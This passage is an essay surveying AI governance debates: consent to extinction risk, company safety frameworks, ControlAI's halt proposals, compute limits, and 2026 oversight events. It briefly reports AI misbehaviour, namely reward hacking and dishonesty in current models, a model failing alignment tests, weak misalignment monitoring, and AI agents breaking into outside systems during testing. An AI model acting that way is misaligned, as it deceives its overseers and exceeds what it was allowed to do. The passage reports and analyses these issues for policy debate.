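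Barak takes a middle position. He thinks AI can help with alignment research, but that the research can't wait for AI to do it. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he rejects the argument that current models are aligned well enough for AIs to "take it from here". Developers have not fully solved dishonesty, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers wanted) or adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Models also fall far short of the reliability that high-stakes uses require, and researchers have to extend alignment from single conversations to vast numbers of agents working at once. He wants alignment to improve faster now. In the example above, that would shorten the wait even if AI's help with safety came late.

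## Whether companies may take the risk without public consent

The Compendium's fourth premise is that the risk AI companies impose on the public is too high, and that a private company may not impose it even if the company honestly thinks it acceptable. Faster progress on alignment, which Barak wants, would lower the risk, but it would not settle who gets to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

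Leahy defended the claim about consent in an online discussion. He sees a great difference between a majority that votes to accept the danger of AGI and one person who imposes it on a whole neighbourhood "because I think I'm a good person". He compared it to an ugly statue in a town square. A villager who hates the statue has a real grievance if one man put it up on his own, but much less of one if the village voted for it.

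A vote on building AGI gives the decision an authority that the losing side can recognize, even though the people who voted against it haven't consented and would die with the rest if it went wrong. A national vote would have this authority only within one country, so an American majority can't accept a risk of extinction on behalf of Brazilians.

Leahy's claim would be much weaker if AI were about as dangerous as an ordinary factory. People impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, without a public vote. But even if the technical premises are badly exaggerated, the risk could still be much larger than that. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths.

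Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. They point out that governments require strict safeguards, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. When experts disagree this much, someone has to choose which estimate to act on, and a company that profits from going ahead is badly placed to choose for everyone.

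Part of the claim would stand even if alignment succeeded completely. Leahy also condemns the idea of a few safety researchers secretly building an aligned AI and using it to stop everyone else. He thinks private citizens may not "greatly upend the lives" of others without their consent or democratic authority. This is an objection to unaccountable power, and it needs a limit, because the printing press and social media also upended people's lives without a public vote.

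A company could reply that it is acting in self-defence, because someone less careful will build AGI if it doesn't. Leahy accepts that self-defence can excuse an act that would otherwise be wrong. The excuse is weaker when a public authority could restrain both the company and its rivals, and weaker still if the company has lobbied against creating such an authority. However, the claim about consent doesn't require a halt, because voters who understood the risk might choose to take it. Anyone who wants a halt must also persuade them that the risk is too high.

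### The dispute over company safety frameworks

For now, companies make most of these decisions under their own safety frameworks. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. A company might promise, for example, to add safeguards once its tests show that a model can carry out major cyberattacks.

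In The Compendium (2024), Leahy and colleagues call this approach reactive. They say it reverses the usual burden of proof, because the law normally requires precautions with a dangerous technology before anyone has been hurt. They also doubt that a warning would bring agreement, since people argue hardest about a threshold when a model seems to be crossing it. Finally, they object that companies can amend their own frameworks, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

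One reader replied that Anthropic had defined its capability levels, and the tests for them, before any model reached them. The safeguards have to be in place when a model reaches a level, so nobody has to be harmed first. This is a good answer to the charge of being "reactive", but the company still builds the model before testing it, and its own staff decide whether it has reached the level.

The claim about the burden of proof also oversimplifies the history. Many product regulations came only after decades of experience and visible harm. Regulators may not be able to wait that long with AI. *Warning shots*, an online essay, argues that politicians could usually wait for a first disaster, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone.

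Legal scholars have argued for years about whether people who create a risk should have to justify it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects a strong version of this rule because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Applied consistently, the rule would also forbid a halt, which could delay useful medicines. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle*, answers that the rule requires firms to research the dangers of their products before harm occurs and justify the risks that remain, not to remove all risk. Sachs finds that it already works this way in parts of US law. The case for public authority needs only Sachs's version, which leaves open how much evidence a regulator should ask for.

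The same reader thought a company should amend its framework as it learns which measures work, so that any version legislators later adopt is sensible. This is reasonable for technical details, since a test that no longer detects danger must be removed. But a company can use the same freedom to loosen a limit just as its next model approaches it. Requiring outside approval for any loosening would keep most of the benefit of revision.

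The companies' safety frameworks cover some dangers better than existing law does. *Most AI governance doesn’t govern*, an online essay that scores AI rules by the risks they address, gives the EU's AI Act 0.5 for security and conflict and OpenAI's framework 2.0. The companies score much worse on economic risks, where Anthropic gets 0.3 and Google DeepMind 0.0. Nobody outside the companies has to enforce the frameworks, though this may be changing. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements. A company may then have to answer publicly for breaking its own policy, but it still sets the standard if it can rewrite the policy.

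In *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026), OpenAI goes beyond self-regulation and calls for public accountability and independent oversight as AI begins to speed up its own development. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, observes that the blueprint assumes a new industry of private assessors. The institute thinks a government body could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess. It also says the plan's strength depends on liability for severe harm, which OpenAI states only as a principle. OpenAI therefore accepts public oversight in general, and the disagreement is about how strong it should be.

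### A Narrow Path

ControlAI designed *A Narrow Path* to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for at least 20 years. In the plan's first phase, countries pass laws and set up institutions to prevent the development of AI that nobody can control. In the second, they build an international system strong enough to withstand secret projects and rivalry between states. In the third, researchers develop a science of intelligence, including reliable ways to measure it, and build AI that is safe by design.

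Miotti explained the 20-year figure in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast. He said a definite number made the drafters check whether their measures would hold for that long, as a mathematician checks a proof. Building institutions and a new science also takes time, and some people tell him that 20 years is too short. Other AI development would continue, and he expects it to transform work and education within five to ten years even without superintelligence.

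ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists measures that a country could adopt now. It would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and dangerous precursors, including automated AI research. Advanced AI development would require a licence. Before running an AI, a company would have to show that the AI will not use forbidden capabilities. This last requirement could itself amount to a ban. Miotti says that developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. If that is true, no company could meet a strict version of the requirement today.

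*A Narrow Path* also forbids AIs from improving other AIs. One reader thought this rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. ControlAI answered that it covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimization instead of writing the code themselves, so it wouldn't affect most software. The reader pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found systems. The definition therefore includes the models that companies want to use as researchers.

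When the podcast's host suggested that worldwide control over technology would be authoritarian, Miotti replied that people aren't allowed to build nuclear weapons in their backyards either, and few people call that tyranny. The comparison works well for huge data centres, which few people own, but less well for algorithms, which researchers can develop on paper and share as text. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some paths to authoritarian power, though they think the present course creates more.

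### Objections to a halt

A critic of the 2024 text wrote that fewer than a dozen people attended protests for a pause, and that its authors had no political means of getting what they wanted. Scher and colleagues also concede that the political will does not yet exist. But Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most lawmakers and members of the public have never heard of the risk, so campaigners should inform them before concluding that they can't be persuaded.

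ControlAI's results offer him some support. In under three months, more than 20 UK parliamentarians backed its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. That suggests it had briefed about 60 people in a parliament of well over a thousand, and those who agreed to a briefing may have been unusually open to the message. It is also easier for a politician to back a campaign publicly than to vote for a ban.

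Public attention has grown since. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that spread online in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction. The reaction fits Alfour's view that ignorance was a large part of the problem. The alarm may not last long enough to produce a treaty.

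Some people who accept the need for rules would still oppose one this broad. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) favours restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks over broad restrictions based on hypothetical risks. This approach suits cyberattacks, which testers can attempt in a controlled setting, but is less suited to an AI's hidden aims, which people may not be able to check for.

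Governments could also prepare for a halt before they agree that they need one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an "Off Switch", an international ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. This might later allow a global moratorium that lasts until there is good reason to think progress can safely resume.

If only careful developers stop, others will overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the deal elsewhere, others might catch up in a couple of years. *Radical Optionality* adds that strict rules could drive development to places with less oversight. These are strong objections to a national halt, and they explain why the proposals aim for a treaty.

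Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also track AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

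Larger hidden stocks would be far more dangerous. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on a rival proposal for a US–China deal, estimates that if auditors inspected data centres and chip factories, the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. If a country had a million H100s and hid 1.5% of them, those 15,000 chips, working together, could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two days. That limit is deliberately low, and a dangerous model might take much more computing, but inspectors would still have to look for large hidden clusters as well as count chips.

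Better algorithms are a further problem because they let developers do more with the same chips. If training became three times as efficient every year, in four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 8 × 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research too, but limits on research are harder to verify than limits on chip use. These difficulties make a 20-year halt much less certain than a halt of a few years, though even the shorter halt would be valuable if researchers used the time well.

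Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors propose combining a halt with automated research, which would be done during the delay. In their scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade spent partly on solving alignment. Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

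A slowdown like this would remove much of the time pressure on automated alignment research. Reviewers could spend months on a result that a racing company would give them days to approve, and companies could test each automated researcher for longer before relying on it. Combining a slowdown with automated research therefore answers the Compendium's worry about timing quite well, but it helps less if the research uses concepts that people can't understand however long they have.

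Relying on AI to solve alignment also conflicts with ControlAI's plan, which would ban automated AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before anyone builds an AGI that could do such research. Both have a reason to be strict if Alfour is right that an AI able to do alignment research could probably do capability research too. A treaty could still let people use existing models as assistants, or license a few closely watched projects. The remaining dispute would be over how capable the AIs doing research should be allowed to become, and a public body could decide that as evidence came in.

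### Restraint, scrutiny and authority in 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that AI companies can restrain themselves. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Critics of company frameworks might not have expected OpenAI to give up a product because of its own tests. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself, and nothing in the episode would have stopped it from releasing the model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

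Anthropic let an outside group, METR, examine its claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR said its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

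This outside scrutiny was useful. METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Ordinary readers could not have discovered this. But METR could not make Anthropic change anything. METR's main reason for reassurance may also not last, because it estimated in November that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

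The US Commerce Department used public authority on June 12, when it invoked export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), describes this and related steps as licensing in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The action shows that a government can take a leading model off the market quickly. It is weaker evidence of public consent, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework, and citizens can hardly approve or reject a standard they can't read.

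The European Commission has a firmer legal basis. Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission is a public authority acting under a published law that elected representatives debated, which comes closest to what Leahy means by a collective decision. But the Act may not give it enough power to impose a halt. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the testing in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. If they are right, the Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market but may have little power over a company that is still developing it or using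 it internally to build the next one.
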